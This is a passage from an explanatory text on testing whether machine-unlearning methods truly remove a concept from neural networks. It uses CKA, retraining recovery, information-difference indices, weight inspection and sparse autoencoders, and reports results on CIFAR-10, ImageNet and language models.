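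The two retrained CIFAR-10 networks differ by more than 30 points, probably in part because the teams trained their networks and probes differently, so no fixed accuracy can serve as a pass mark. POUR-P projects the activations of the layer just before the output, much as an engineer might project out a concept vector, but a newly trained probe could still find the class.

Networks retrained from different random weights also differ from each other. Yong and colleagues trained ten of them to measure this variation, and compared representations with centred kernel alignment (CKA). If X and Y hold two networks' activations for the same images, with one row per image and each column's average subtracted, then

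CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖).

The matrix XXᵀ contains the dot product of the activations for every pair of images, and ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. CKA is 1 when both networks have the same pattern of similarities between images. Rotating the activations with a matrix Q does not change CKA, since (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XXᵀ. CKA therefore avoids the problem that rotation causes for filter labels.

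For images of the forgotten class, the CKA between pairs of retrained networks ranged from about 0.78 to 0.84. The CKA between SCRUB's network and the retrained ones was 0.52, even though its probe result had matched retraining. On six measures of this kind, Yong and colleagues resampled the ten retrained networks 10,000 times and counted how often another network fell outside the resulting range. An eleventh retrained network fell outside it less than 2% of the time on five measures and 18% on the sixth. Networks from the seven unlearning methods fell outside it at least 99% of the time on every measure, except for POUR-P on two measures.

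This is strong evidence that the methods do not reproduce retraining, but a network can differ from a retrained one without having kept the concept. UNSIR had a CKA of 0.02, and its accuracy on the other classes had fallen to 28%, so the low CKA reflects general damage. Yong and colleagues also stress that falling inside the range does not show that a network has forgotten the concept. The engineer needs the probe and the scores for other concepts to interpret either result.

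The choice of layer also matters. In the first three of the four ResNet-18 stages compared, even the original network had a CKA of about 0.9 with a retrained one. Early layers seem to change little when a class is left out of training, so a vector for "airplane" that still works there would not show that unlearning had failed.

Brief retraining is another test, since a class that returns unusually quickly was probably still present in some form. After SSD and one other method, the forgotten class returned sooner than it did in the retrained networks. Brief retraining and linear probing can give different results. After a method called Amnesiac, the class did not return in the time allowed, but a linear probe could still recognise 75% of its pictures.

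### Classifiers that are not linear

Jeon and colleagues developed a measure that can detect a concept even when a linear probe cannot. For each layer, they freeze the network up to that point and give the layers after it new random weights. They then train these later layers to distinguish the forgotten class from everything else. The result is an estimate I of the mutual information between the layer's activations and membership of the class, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Their information difference index (IDI) compares three networks:

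IDI = Σ (I_unlearned − I_retrained) / Σ (I_original − I_retrained),

where both sums run over the layers. A score of 1 means that the unlearned network has as much information about the class as the original, and 0 means as much as a retrained one. This is the same calculation that gave 80% in the invented example. The results below are for one class of CIFAR-10 in ResNet-18 and five classes of ImageNet in ResNet-50.

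| Method | IDI, CIFAR-10 | IDI, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| SalUn | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| Further training without the class | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| SCRUB | −0.06 | 0.52 |
| COLA | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Random labels left most of the information in place in both networks, which agrees with the probe results on CIFAR-10. SCRUB and SalUn swapped ranks between the two datasets, so a method that passes on one network may fail on another. COLA did well on Jeon and colleagues' measure, which is unsurprising because it is their own method and acts directly on the activations.

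The index sums differences across layers, so an excess in one layer can cancel a shortfall in another, and a total of 0 does not guarantee that each layer matches the retrained model. The estimate is also a lower bound on the true mutual information, so a poorly trained classifier can make a layer appear to contain less information than it does.

The opposite risk is that a powerful classifier learns the concept during its own training. If it takes its input from an early layer, it receives nearly everything in the picture and could learn to recognise dogs much as a new network would. Its success then tells us little about what the original network learned, so comparison with a retrained network matters even more here than for a linear probe.

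### Traces in the weights

All these tests infer what a network contains from its activations. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used networks small enough to inspect the weights directly. They trained two-layer networks to decide whether a logical formula was true, such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)". Each group of variables joined by "and" is a clause and stands for one concept. The clauses are visible as patterns in the first layer's weights.

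The experiment used unlearning settings that stopped the network from detecting one clause but still let it detect the others. It compared the clause's weights before and after unlearning by cosine distance, which is 0 for the same direction and 1 for a right angle. The distance was at most 0.002 when unlearning trained the network to do badly on the clause, and at most 0.017 when it subtracted a weight change associated with learning the clause. The clause's pattern was therefore almost intact in networks that no longer responded to it. Further training on unrelated clauses often brought the response back, and the weights moved back almost exactly along the path unlearning had taken.

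The third method, distillation, trained a student network to imitate the original on the other clauses only. Its distances were close to 1, and training on unrelated clauses never restored the lost one. This failure to recover the clause is better evidence of removal than the distance, which could also be close to 1 if the student, starting from new random weights, stored the same clause in different neurons. These networks have only two layers and very simple concepts, so the results show how a trace can survive, but not how often this happens in a network such as AlexNet.

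A search can also miss a trace because the concept accounts for very little of a layer's activity. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, studied this in language models trained on facts about fictitious authors. A standard sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations, so its training favors features that account for a lot of variation. In one layer of a Qwen model, the three largest directions of background activity had about 329 times the energy (average squared size) of the three largest directions that remained in the activations for the fictitious authors to be forgotten after the background directions were removed.

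Zehavi and colleagues therefore added a training objective that rewards features for responding to one author and not to other text. They measured selectivity by dividing a feature's average activity on the author by its average activity on the background. For the five most selective features per author, this ratio averaged 1.9 in a standard sparse autoencoder, 4.0 with the new objective, and 24.5 when they also reserved part of the dictionary for the authors. An engineer who searches only a standard dictionary might find no selective feature for a narrow concept that the layer still contains. Net2Vec is less prone to this problem because it uses labels to look for the concept directly.

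The study's method subtracts the selected features in one layer while the model is running, but does not remove the authors from the model's weights. Earlier layers still process the authors as before, and switching off the subtraction restores the original model. The study did not test what other unlearning methods leave behind.
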